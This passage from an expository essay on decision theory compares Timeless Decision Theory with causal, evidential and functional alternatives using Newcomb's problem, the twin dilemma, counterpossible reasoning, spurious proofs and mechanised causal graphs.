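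The third possibility is that the soda interferes with the act. Suppose that with probability r it moves the subject's hand to the matching ice cream, whatever she has decided. If half the subjects decide on each flavour, r has to be 80% to produce the 90% correlation. Deciding on vanilla then raises the chance of eating it by only 20 percentage points, so it raises her expected winnings by $200. If r were 100%, her decision would not affect what she ate, and TDT would rank the two decisions equally.

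EDT does worse with such disturbances, and self-knowledge doesn't help, because the disturbances leave no trace in the agent's inputs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it decided, after which it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If an evidential agent believes that it almost always takes $1, then taking $100 is evidence that a ray has struck and that the agent will lose $900 overall. It therefore takes the $1, which makes its belief true. An agent that intervenes on its decision function keeps the probability of a ray strike unchanged, so it takes the $100.

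### A lesion with an observer

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* denies that there is a sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose a condition S, like the lesion, tends to make people take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. If no Predictor is involved, the theory recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent examines S, sees that it will make somebody take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that a defender would now recommend taking one box, and he finds it arbitrary that the agent's involvement should matter so much. One could also make S gradually more complicated until it resembled a Predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would reverse the recommendation.

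The graph depends on whether the contents of the box would differ if the player's computation had a different output, not on whether an agent is involved. An observer who fills the box whenever S is present would do so whatever the output was, so the player should take both boxes. If the observer instead works out which computation S makes the player run and what that computation outputs, and fills the box only if the output is "one box", the player should take one box.

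The transition between these observers can be gradual. If the observer is of the second kind with probability g, the player is in the same position as Andy when he was unsure which program the Predictor ran. The advantage of taking one box rises smoothly with g, and the two options have equal value at the point where the advice changes. A sudden change in advice would be a problem only if g jumped or had no definite value. That leads back to MacAskill's other objection, that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs.

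MacAskill's other example is a Predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This Predictor does better than chance without representing anyone's reasoning, so the theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic Predictors would be like this, and that the intuitive case for taking one box never depended on how the prediction was made. Demski suggested to him that defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases. This seems right if nationality is all that matters, because a Scot who takes both boxes will usually find the million there anyway. But the Predictor must have learned about Scots from earlier players. If many of them reached their choices by the same reasoning as the present player, a different output from that reasoning would have changed both their choices and the prediction. A Scottish player therefore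 has to estimate what share of those earlier Scots reasoned as she does.

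## Supposing that a fixed computation had a different output

To find Andy's best choice, TDT sets the node for his decision computation to "one box", then to "both boxes", and compares the consequences. But a computation has only one output. If Andy's computation outputs "one box", a world in which it outputs "both boxes" is as impossible as a world in which 678 × 987 is 669168. Supposing that a computation has an output other than its actual one is called a counterlogical. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* raises the problem for any deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. The agent will take only one action, so an account of what would happen if it took another has to describe a deterministic part of the world doing something it doesn't do.

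### Known and unknown impossibilities

Yudkowsky admits that timeless agents imagine impossible worlds, but argues that causal agents do something worse. His argument has four steps:

1. Given an agent's exact beliefs and algorithm, its output is fixed. Every option it considers except one therefore belongs to a logically impossible world.
2. People can reason coherently about an impossible world as long as they don't know it is impossible. Before anybody had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could ask what would follow if it were false. Anyone who supposes this now can derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction anything follows.
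3. A causal agent who imagines taking one box while box B stays empty is imagining that one computation gives different outputs in Andy and in his simulation. The agent can see that this is impossible while imagining it.
4. A timeless agent always imagines the two outputs changing together. She doesn't yet know her own output, so she doesn't know which of the worlds she imagines are impossible.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Yudkowsky's charge that causal agents consult visibly inconsistent worlds. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). When a causal theorist considers taking one box, he writes, she imagines that her decision function outputs "one box", which is possible. If the story includes an exact simulation, she also has to explain why the simulation chose differently. She can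 imagine that Andy's hardware misfired at 8 a.m., so that he no longer ran the simulated computation. That world is consistent, though it may be an odd one to consult when deciding what to do. Schwarz isn't sure what CDT should consult instead. In *Why would you do that?*, he says his one worry about the theory is how exactly to spell it out.

The claim about timeless agents has a weakness too. Newcomb's problem is so simple that an agent who understands TDT can work out in a few lines that she will take one box. By the comparison with Fermat's Last Theorem, she should then be unable to reason about taking both. Yudkowsky replies that she doesn't know her decision as a logical fact if she admits even a tiny possibility that further thought will change it. But he says elsewhere in the paper that the difference between a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and zero should rarely matter to a decision. And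 if tiny doubts are enough, a causal agent can have one about whether the simulation is faithful.

A better defence would depend on what an agent needs in order to compare her options, rather than on ignorance. She has to leave open what she will output, but not whether two working copies of a computation agree.

### Testing the four arguments

EDT, CDT and TDT differ only in the probabilities they assign to the consequences of an act. Observation can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns acts that the agent doesn't perform. Yudkowsky gives four arguments for imagining these acts in the timeless way: the agent can test its predictions, it sees no inconsistency in them, it uses one graph for itself and for others, and it wins more money.

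A timeless agent that is curious about taking both boxes can try it once and will find $1,000, as it predicted. A causal agent may lose money on a bet if it estimates the chance that box B is full from past games without considering its own decision. Suppose the Predictor has filled box B in 63 of 100 games, and the experimenters add a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that returns $500 if box B is full. The agent values the bet at 0.63 × $500 = $315, which is more than the $100 stake, so it presses the button. But the Predictor has foreseen that it will take both boxes, so box B is empty and the agent leaves with $900.

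A careful causal agent predicts its own choice first and avoids the bet. If it then decides to try taking only box B, it has to revise its predictions. It now expects to find a million dollars there and believes that taking both boxes would pay $1,001,000. Yudkowsky objects that nobody lets physicists change their predictions on hearing that someone plans an unusual experiment. The causal agent can reply that its forecast of what it will find is correct, and that taking one box doesn't test its separate claim about what it would have got by taking both boxes with the same contents.

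Yudkowsky describes an experiment whose results would match what causal decision theory says. A force unknown to the Predictor presses the button in the agent's place. If it presses "only box B" for a two-boxer, she will get nothing. If it presses "both boxes" for a one-boxer, she will get $1,001,000.

A timeless agent would predict the same results. Her graph has an arrow from her decision to her act but none from her act to the contents of box B, so an outside force changes only the act. The two sides agree about the results of both experiments but disagree about which one resembles a decision. In an ordinary game, nothing outside the player presses the button, which is a good reason to prefer the timeless experiment. But that reason concerns what deciding is, and no observation could establish it.

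The argument from a single graph is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky accuses Bob, the causal theorist who watched a thousand games, of treating himself as a special case. But Bob can say that every earlier one-boxer would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes, in which case he applies the same forecasts and counterfactuals to everybody.

Yudkowsky also wants a graph that draws no boundary between the agent and the rest of nature, because agents are part of the world. He points out that a causal graph of the entire universe would have nobody outside it to intervene. TDT moves the boundary from the agent's body to its computation, but it doesn't fully meet this standard either, because it still cuts any arrows into the decision node.

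Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that, since nobody can observe counterfactuals, agents should pick a rule for them that leads to rewarding outcomes. He sees no benefit in believing that the Allies would still have won the Second World War if a black hole had swallowed the Solar System in 1933. In Newcomb's problem, players who follow the timeless rule do leave richer. But "which rule would pay me more?" is itself a counterfactual question, and a causal theorist will hold the contents of the boxes fixed and answer that two-boxing pays more. Schwarz complains that nobody has a neutral measure of performance by which the newer theory always wins. Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive for somebody designing an agent before any Predictor has examined it, but it doesn't by itself settle what a player with filled boxes in front of her should hold fixed.

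### Gardner's prime number

In 1974 the science writer Martin Gardner proposed a version of Newcomb's problem meant to make the contents of box B seem as fixed as possible. Box B is now transparent and contains a piece of paper with a large integer written on it. The player gets a million dollars if the number is prime, but she has no way of testing whether it is. The Predictor wrote a prime number if and only if it predicted that she would take only box B. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could make a prime number composite.

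Yudkowsky agrees, and notes that Gardner's example of something completely fixed is the output of a computation. The player's decision is also the output of a computation, so, he writes, "nothing we do can possibly change our own decisions." If it is pointless to choose with the number in mind because the player can't change it, then it should be pointless to deliberate at all, because the player can't change the decision either.

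Yudkowsky thinks the trouble comes from the word "change". We say an egg changes if it is whole at 7 a.m. and broken at 8 a.m., because we use one name for two variables with different values. The state of the egg at 8 a.m. has only one value and never changes, whether 8 a.m. is in the past or the future. When people say they have changed the future, he suggests, they mean that their prediction of it has changed. He proposes that decision theorists say that decisions determine outcomes instead of saying that they change them.

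Yudkowsky contrasts this with a world in which decisions wouldn't matter. An alien Author writes a novel and re-enacts it with living players, while hidden machines restore the plot whenever someone departs from it. If Hitler refuses to start the Second World War, the machines alter him or find another German to do it. As far as Yudkowsky knows, our world has no such machines, so even if the future is already settled, people's decisions partly determine it.

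In a timeless decision diagram of Gardner's problem, the player's decision computation has an arrow to the prediction, which determines the number the Predictor writes down. If the computation's output is set to "both boxes", the paper has a different, composite number on it. The player has already seen the paper, so she has to suppose that she would have seen a different number, but she doesn't have to suppose that arithmetic would have been different.

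This answers the two-boxer who argues that nobody can change what is in the box, since nobody can change the future in that sense either. It doesn't answer one who argues, without appealing to change, that the choice doesn't cause what is in the box. Causal theorists can agree that acts determine their effects, but they deny that the contents of box B are among those effects.

### Why the agent cannot reason freely from "I choose A6"

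If an agent may suppose an output it won't give, it also needs a rule about what to infer from that supposition. Drescher's agent knew that it always maximises, so it wrongly inferred from "I choose A6" that A6 must be worth at least as much as A7.

The inference is good when the agent learns what it really chose. In the discussion under *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines that the agent loses its memory and a trustworthy source tells it that it chose A6. The agent should conclude that it had rated A6 highest. He compares this with two ways of reasoning about President Kennedy's assassination. If we learn that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we should conclude that somebody else did. But if Oswald hadn't shot him, then on the standard account nobody would have. A decision requires the second kind of reasoning, which TDT carries out through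 surgery on its causal graph.

Readers suggested doing without the surgery. One proposed that the agent simulate a version of itself that chooses A6 and believes A6 is best, without adopting that belief. Yudkowsky answered that the agent would then need exact rules about which beliefs it may carry over from the simulation, and that Pearl's graphs already have such rules. Wei Dai described a program that replaces its own call with "return A6", runs the world forward and adds up the utility. This procedure requires no explanation of why the program returned A6. Dai also wanted to keep the assumption that A6 was best while predicting what similar agents would do, then discard it before calculating the utility.

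Drescher replied that he had never expected TDT to make the mistake. He had meant the example to show that an agent must specify what it holds fixed.

### Spurious proofs

Agents that choose by proving theorems about their options have the same difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows how it makes decisions. The agent looks for proofs of what it will get from each choice, then takes the option with the better proven result. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing".

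Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem, which also makes Slepnev's programs cooperate, it can prove P. The agent therefore takes $5 when it could have had $10.

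*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. P is true, so the agent has made no error of logic, but it has mistaken a fact about what it does for a fact about what the other option is worth, much as Drescher's agent does with A6. Checking short proofs first doesn't help, because spurious proofs can be short, and they barely get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. A little uncertainty doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure of its situation can still find the spurious proof for the case it considers 95% likely.

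*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes how an adversary could use a similar argument to exploit an agent that obeys proofs about its own behaviour and make it take any action. The remedy is an agent that defies such proofs, so if it finds a proof that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. A sound formal system can't prove a falsehood, so no such proof exists, and the argument that led to P fails.

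Surgery on a decision node would block the spurious argument more directly, because the agent would ignore everything that determines its output when it supposes a different output. But an agent that reasons by proof can't perform this surgery, because it has a list of theorems instead of a graph.

### Schwarz's objection

TDT's successor requires the same kind of supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of it the theory's "main drawback" compared with CDT. Schwarz thinks the problem is worse than they suggest. He knows of no good model for supposing something impossible, and he doubts that any such model could work the way they need it to.

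Mathematicians suppose false statements in order to refute them. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. If the theory's suppositions work the same way, supposing a wrong output also leads to a contradiction, from which every statement follows. If the theory had recommended two-boxing, box B would then have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars.

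An agent using a timeless decision diagram avoids contradiction because it doesn't derive every consequence of its supposition. It sets D to "both boxes", follows the arrows to the simulated choice, the contents of the box and the payoff, and stops. But someone has to choose the arrows, and mathematics doesn't determine which consequences of a false statement to keep.

The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests using the contradictions. If everything is provable in the worlds where the theory recommends something it doesn't actually recommend, perhaps an agent could discard those worlds and keep the one that remains. The post describes this idea as speculative. The idea's main fault is that the remaining world contains whatever the agent actually does, wise or not. The agent with the spurious proof would keep the world where it takes $5.

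Schwarz also argues that the supposition makes the agent's probabilities incoherent, because the agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that those axioms rule out. This adds little to the incoherence that TDT already allows, since anyone who gives a 50% probability to a wrong answer to a multiplication problem is incoherent in the same way.

His remaining worry is whether the theory, if it gave a different answer to one problem, would still give the same answers to others. If not, it might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act somewhere else. A commenter on Schwarz's post gave the example of an aircraft with three identical autopilots, which carries out any command on which two of them agree. If an autopilot holds the other two fixed, its own command makes no difference, because they outvote it. Supposing that their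 shared program had a different output solves this. But the program runs many times a second in almost identical circumstances. If the supposition also changed the program's earlier commands, it would contradict the flight instruments, and the commenter expected the plane to crash.

TDT's definition of a computation helps here, because each new set of instrument readings is a new input. Each run therefore has its own node, and setting one node doesn't change the earlier ones. However, Yudkowsky also lets a single node cover Andy's reasoning in rooms of different colours. The designer of the graph has to decide which differences between inputs matter, so Schwarz's question remains, now as a question about where to draw arrows.

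Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about the twin prime conjecture being false, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction of its act would differ if its algorithm had a different output. People are fairly good at answering such questions, which shows that useful rules of thumb exist. But the mathematicians don't know which claim is contradictory, so the comparison doesn't cover an agent that has already proved what it will do.

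### Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents

Philosophers call a conditional such as "if 7 were even, it would be divisible by 2" a counterpossible. On the account that David Lewis made standard in 1973, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the closest possible worlds where its first part does. If there are no such worlds, the conditional is true by default, so every counterpossible is true and none can guide a choice. Schwarz notes in *Counterfactuals and Counterexamples* that this result is controversial, and mentions alleged counterexamples from Field and Katz. Logicians are still working on alternatives, including the one in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

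In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek replies to Schwarz, although he is a causal decision theorist too. He lists several accounts on which some counterpossibles are false. Daniel Nolan and others add impossible worlds to Lewis's ranking of worlds by closeness. Jonathan Schaffer, Alastair Wilson and others extend causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, which is close to what TDT does. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak treat a counterpossible as a change in the meaning of words. On this view, supposing that a contradiction is true means considering a language in which "not" means something else.

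The change-of-meaning account also answers the worry about incoherent probabilities. The theorist can state the laws of probability using the ordinary meaning of "not", while the agent uses another meaning inside the supposition. The agent may then be certain of a sentence that looks like a contradiction without breaking any of the theorist's laws. Kocurek concedes that the account doesn't determine which reinterpretations are reasonable. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows that even a false sum has many. Somebody who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might mean that addition has an exception for this one pair, that "1048" names another number, or that everything to the right of the equals sign is in base 16.

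Schwarz and Kocurek ask whether the theory needs impossible suppositions. Instead of supposing that her algorithm has a different output, a player could suppose that she is a person with a different algorithm. This is possible, and it seems to give the desired answer in Newcomb's problem, because a Predictor who examined a different sort of player would have made a different prediction. Kocurek thinks this supposition also suits most people better, because they don't know which algorithm they run.

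It suits TDT less well. TDT conditions on the agent's code, so she has to suppose that the algorithm she actually has gives a different output. Kocurek points out that this conflicts with Nolan's principle that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. By that principle, a player who imagines choosing differently should first imagine having a different algorithm. Kocurek allows that an artificial agent able to read its own source code might reasonably hold its algorithm fixed.

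Supposing that a player has a different algorithm is possible, but it also fails in a case that matters to TDT. Two players may have independently arrived at the same algorithm, like the Mayan and Chinese engineers who built multiplying devices. If one player imagines having a different algorithm, the other's stays the same, and defecting looks better by the usual argument. Cooperating looks better only if she supposes that the algorithm they share has a different output.

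## Other places in the graph where an agent could intervene

A TDT agent compares its options by supposing that a fixed computation has outputs it doesn't have. The agent could avoid these impossible suppositions by intervening on a physical cause of both its act and the prediction, if it could find one. Salamon's 2009 post *Decision theory* compares three nodes that an agent could treat as its choice, of which Yudkowsky uses only the third.

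### The act, the make-up and the output

All three of Salamon's agents compare their options by Pearl's surgery, but each performs it on a different node.

The first agent intervenes on its physical act, as in causal decision theory (CDT). In Newcomb's problem, this intervention doesn't change the contents of box B, so the agent takes both boxes.

The second agent sets its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its acts. The Predictor scans this circuitry, so the graph has arrows from the innards to both the prediction and the act. Innards that lead the agent to take only box B would also have led the Predictor to fill it. The agent therefore takes only box B.

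The third agent sets the output of the algorithm that it carries out, and it also takes one box, for the reasons TDT gives.

To distinguish the second agent from the third, Salamon has them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against Clippy, an imaginary machine whose only goal is paperclips. Clippy can't scan the other player, so that player's circuitry has no effect on Clippy's act. The second agent, the innards agent, holds Clippy's act fixed and defects. The third agent cooperates if it is likely enough that Clippy's act comes from the same algorithm as its own.

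| Node the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with Clippy |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its physical make-up | Takes one box | Defects |
| The output of its algorithm | Takes one box | Cooperates if Clippy probably runs the same algorithm |

Because of the surgery, each agent has to treat its chosen node as uncorrelated with everything that isn't downstream of it. The innards agent, for example, has to treat its own circuitry as uncorrelated with Clippy's, even if it knows the two are alike.

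The innards agent also has a problem with timing. Andy's make-up at 7 a.m., when the experimenters copy him, is a separate variable from his make-up at 8 a.m., when he chooses. If he sets the later one, he cuts its link to the earlier one, so the prediction stays the same and he takes both boxes. To favour one box, he has to treat his make-up at 7 a.m. as his choice, although he is still deliberating at 8 a.m.

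### Spohn's decision node

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 until a few years before he published *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). Two-boxers usually say they end up poorer because the Predictor rewards irrationality, an excuse he had come to find "self-pitying". In the paper, he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, and he develops the argument alongside Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle.

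In Kavka's puzzle, a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the reward depends only on its reading. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and because you know this in advance, it seems you can't form the intention.

Spohn thinks the usual graph of the puzzle leaves out the most important variable, the decision. It has nodes only for acts and other events. He adds a decision node, which stands for the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to act, and calls the result a reflexive decision graph. Each act in such a graph has exactly one parent, a decision node, which can also have effects other than the act. Spohn says his whole argument depends on this possibility. He defends it by pointing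 out that people read one another's intentions from faces and gestures all the time.

If an agent decides before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the agent's action at noon. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, while deciding not to drink brings neither. The agent should therefore decide to drink, which includes refusing to reconsider at noon.

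Spohn calls the decision node in Newcomb's problem B*. Eells had already drawn a graph with such a node, in which an unknown factor X influences both B* and the prediction. A player who knows her own B* learns nothing more about X from her act, so she takes both boxes. Spohn removes X and makes B* the common cause, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. In Spohn's graph, deciding to take one box makes it likely that the million is there.

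Spohn then shows how to remove B* and return to an ordinary graph. Once a common cause is deleted, the graph needs an arrow between its two effects to record their correlation. That arrow would normally run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. But CDT cuts every arrow into an act, so the correlation would be lost. Spohn therefore points the arrow from the act back to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it represents a hidden common cause, not backwards causation. He argues that it shouldn't matter whether the decision's other effects come before or after the act, since the causal structure is the same either way.

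Spohn insists that this is still CDT, because every arrow in the reflexive graph represents ordinary causation. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that someone with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would neither have the desire nor smoke.

The weak point is the timing of the player's decision. B* can influence the prediction only if it comes first, but players usually hear about the game after the Predictor has finished. Spohn replies that a player may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating, much as people already believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits that this sounds strange. The reply also doesn't help a player who was still undecided when the Predictor examined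 her. Her decision comes after the prediction, so by Spohn's own method she should take both boxes.

A logical node has no date, so TDT doesn't have this difficulty. Andy can decide at 8 a.m., and the simulated choice at 7 a.m. still depends on the output of the computation that he and his copy share. Spohn's node B*, by contrast, is an event in one brain and affects other things only through ordinary causal chains. Two players who have never been in contact have separate decision nodes, and setting one doesn't change the other. Intervening on Spohn's node therefore gives a player no reason to cooperate with Clippy.

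On the other hand, Spohn's agent never supposes anything impossible, because she could have decided otherwise. She also doesn't need to know whether two physical processes carry out the same computation. If the goal is only to justify one-boxing by players who decide early, Spohn's node requires fewer assumptions than a logical node.

### When a choice is not an intervention

Salamon's agents all treat their choices as interventions. According to the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, this assumption is the real point of disagreement between causal and evidential theorists. Both can calculate expected utility the same way, but only the causal theorist thinks choosing sets the act from outside the system. Reuben Stern takes up their suggestion in his dissertation, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016), and argues against Pearl's view that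 agents should always regard themselves as intervening.

An intervention on an act is a cause of the act that must be independent of its other causes. If a player could set her act through such a cause, the act would sometimes differ from the prediction. So if the prediction matches the act in every possible case, not just in those observed so far, no such cause can exist and she can't intervene on her act. Stern thinks she still has a decision to make, because she doesn't yet know what she will do. He says she should use ordinary conditional probabilities and take one box. He says the same about a Predictor who is right 95% of the time and whose errors have no further cause. The expected payoff is then $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for both.

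A player may be unsure whether her choice is an intervention. She could average the causal and evidential expected payoffs, weighted by her confidence in each possibility. With the 95% accurate Predictor and equal weight on each, taking one box has an expected payoff $449,000 higher than taking both. Taking both is better only if she is more than 899/900 sure that she is intervening.

Stern rejects this average because a choice can fail to be an intervention in more than one way. In his example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. A weird obsession with Halloween also causes yellowish skin, and gets children ostracised at school. Moriah suspects her plan may come from such an obsession, but knows it doesn't come from iron deficiency. Under the average, the risk of fatigue would still count against the costume.

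His own rule evaluates the intention instead of the act. Moriah considers each causal graph she thinks possible, including those with an arrow from the obsession to her intention, and weights each by its probability. Where such an arrow exists, she leaves it in place. The risk of ostracism then counts against the costume, but fatigue doesn't.

Stern puts his node in the same place as Spohn but doesn't always cut the arrows into it. In the smoking gene case, if the gene may have influenced the agent's intention, then under his rule the correlation with cancer is a reason not to smoke. Stern accepts this result, but a TDT agent chews gum in the corresponding case.

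### Conditioning on the output

An agent can also keep Yudkowsky's node without performing the surgery. Wei Dai called Yudkowsky's version "causal" and his own "evidential" in a response to the summary of TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

Let S be the agent's program and T a strategy, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs. For each strategy T, Dai's agent provisionally adds the axiom that S is logically equivalent to T, recomputes its probabilities, including those for logical facts it is unsure about, and calculates the expected utility. It then picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, the axiom that S takes one box implies that the Predictor's copy of S does too, so the agent doesn't need causal arrows or graph surgery.

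Dai thought this was simpler and asked what the causal version gained from its added complexity. One answer was that a causal graph can show when the causation behind a correlation runs the wrong way. In an example of Drescher's, a person who crosses the street only when it is safe might wrongly reason that if she crosses now, it must be safe. An added axiom about S allows the same mistake if the agent also knows how S makes its choices, as in the A6 example.

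The evidential version therefore has to leave some facts about S out of the calculation, and adding an axiom doesn't determine which ones. Surgery excludes them automatically, but it requires a graph that somebody has to draw by hand. Dai's procedure requires only probabilities for logical statements, and research on logical uncertainty at least offers a method for assigning those.

Another reply suggested that the two versions might coincide if the agent also stopped updating on its observations, as in Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Its writer wasn't sure this would work.

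### Nodes for the rules behind each variable

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, by Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, compares these proposals using a single kind of graph. A mechanised causal graph gives every ordinary variable an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its other parents. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule.

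Their graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision, the prediction and the payoff, plus a mechanism for each. An arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because the Predictor responds to the kind of agent it faces. This arrow accounts for the correlation between decision and prediction, so the graph doesn't need a separate node for the agent's earlier state of mind.

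MacDermott and colleagues then sort decision theories by how they compute expected utility and by what they evaluate. To compute expected utility, evidential theories condition, causal theories intervene in a graph of physical causes, and functional theories intervene in a graph that also has logical dependence. "Updateful" theories evaluate a single decision given the agent's observations, while "updateless" theories evaluate a whole decision rule and ignore the observations. This gives six theories, which they test on Newcomb's problem, the twin dilemma, and a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box B. In that version, the Predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the player to take only that box after seeing it full.

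| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT matches Salamon's innards agent. The decision rule physically influences the Predictor, so setting it changes the prediction. Whether this also changes the twin's rule depends on what "changing my decision rule" means when both players' rules come from the same source code. It can mean changing what the code physically compiled into in one machine, which doesn't affect the twin. Only functional theories use the other meaning, which is changing how the code compiles everywhere, including in the twin.

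S. A. Barnett defends a theory of the physical kind in an Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. Barnett thinks CDT is right about which kind of dependence matters but is a poor guide to action when predictors or simulations are involved. The thesis proposes that agents choose policies instead of acts.

One advantage of a physical graph is that experiments could supply its probabilities. For CDT, an experimenter would randomly assign acts to agents similar to the player, in a way the Predictor couldn't foresee. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign whole decision rules. Updateless EDT needs only observed frequencies. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking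 lesion. Dai intended his own theory to be evidential, but they classify it as functional because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT on the smoking lesion.

The mechanisms also help with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem when a contrary player takes one box if and only if box B is empty. A Predictor that fills the box when it expects her to take one box would always be wrong, and a graph with arrows between her decision and the prediction would contain a loop. If the prediction depends on her decision rule instead, the loop disappears. The Predictor then only has to work out what she would do if she saw a full box, which it can predict correctly.

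TDT falls between the updateful and updateless groups. Like an updateful theory, it evaluates an output for the situation the agent is in. But according to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, it doesn't hold fixed the agent's observations downstream of that output.

Later work has used mechanised graphs for other purposes. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses them to represent games with several players. An arrow into a player's decision rule means that the best rule depends on the mechanism the arrow comes from.

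### Whether TDT is a form of CDT

Yudkowsky describes TDT as an extension of causal decision networks, and it uses the do-operator in the same way as CDT. The two theories differ in where the agent intervenes as well as in the graph. As in the twin dilemma, a causal agent that adds a logical node to its graph must also move its intervention to that node to follow TDT.

Some forum readers have argued that the agent can still intervene on the act itself. They say that a graph in which the act and the prediction are independent contradicts the story's stipulation that the Predictor is reliable. They would draw an arrow from the act to the prediction, after which ordinary surgery on the act favours taking one box. Others reply that arrows in a causal graph have to represent physical causes, and the act comes too late to cause the prediction. The Predictor's reliability doesn't settle which graph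 is right, because a graph with the agent's earlier state as a common cause fits the same record. Spohn's shadow arrow provides the graph the first group wants, but he has to assume an early decision to justify it.

Drescher, replying to Yudkowsky in 2009, restated TDT as a theory about physical acts. In both CDT and TDT, the question is what would be true if this agent performed this act. Under CDT, the answer is whatever is causally downstream of the act. Under TDT, it is whatever is downstream of the computation that the agent approximately carries out, wherever something approximately carries it out. Drescher believed that this was TDT in other words. He found the wording useful because people already think about the consequences of their acts and would need a reason to start using a different kind of "if".

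On this reading, the two theories have the same form but differ in what a counterfactual means. Whether TDT then counts as causal depends on how one defines CDT. Spohn points out that two-boxing can't be the definition, because Eells, an evidential theorist, recommended two boxes. TDT is causal if the term covers any theory that chooses by intervening in a graph, and MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe FDT as a modified version of CDT. TDT isn't causal if the term covers only theories that consider just the physical effects of a choice.

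In a purely physical graph, an agent could justify cooperating with its twin only by intervening on a cause they share, such as the writing of their source code. Players who arrived at the same algorithm independently have no such shared cause, so they could not justify cooperating this way.

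## Whether other agents would choose to become timeless agents

Once the Predictor has left, a causal decision theorist has no reason of her own to intervene on a logical node, so Yudkowsky asks what she would want before then. He claims that causal and evidential agents able to rewrite themselves would choose to imitate a timeless agent on "a large class of problems". Five of his paper's thirteen sections lead up to this claim without mentioning logical nodes.

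### Wishing for a different algorithm

The argument begins with dynamically inconsistent agents, whose later selves overturn their earlier plans. The Allais paradox gives an example. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yudkowsky shows how to make money from someone with these preferences. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, a switch determines whether the player gets the certain $2,400 or the 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. Before noon, her overall chances are 34% for the $2,400 and 33% for the $2,500, so she pays a penny to set the switch to the $2,500 gamble. If the game continues after the roll, she prefers the certain $2,400 and pays another penny to switch back.

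A causal agent that wishes to commit to one box in advance seems to have the same fault, but it can reply that it always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and that an early commitment influences the Predictor while a late decision doesn't. Yudkowsky isn't persuaded, since people who take one box on the spot get the same million as people who committed earlier. But he moves to a broader test that doesn't depend on settling this, under which an agent is reflectively inconsistent if it wishes it had a different decision algorithm.

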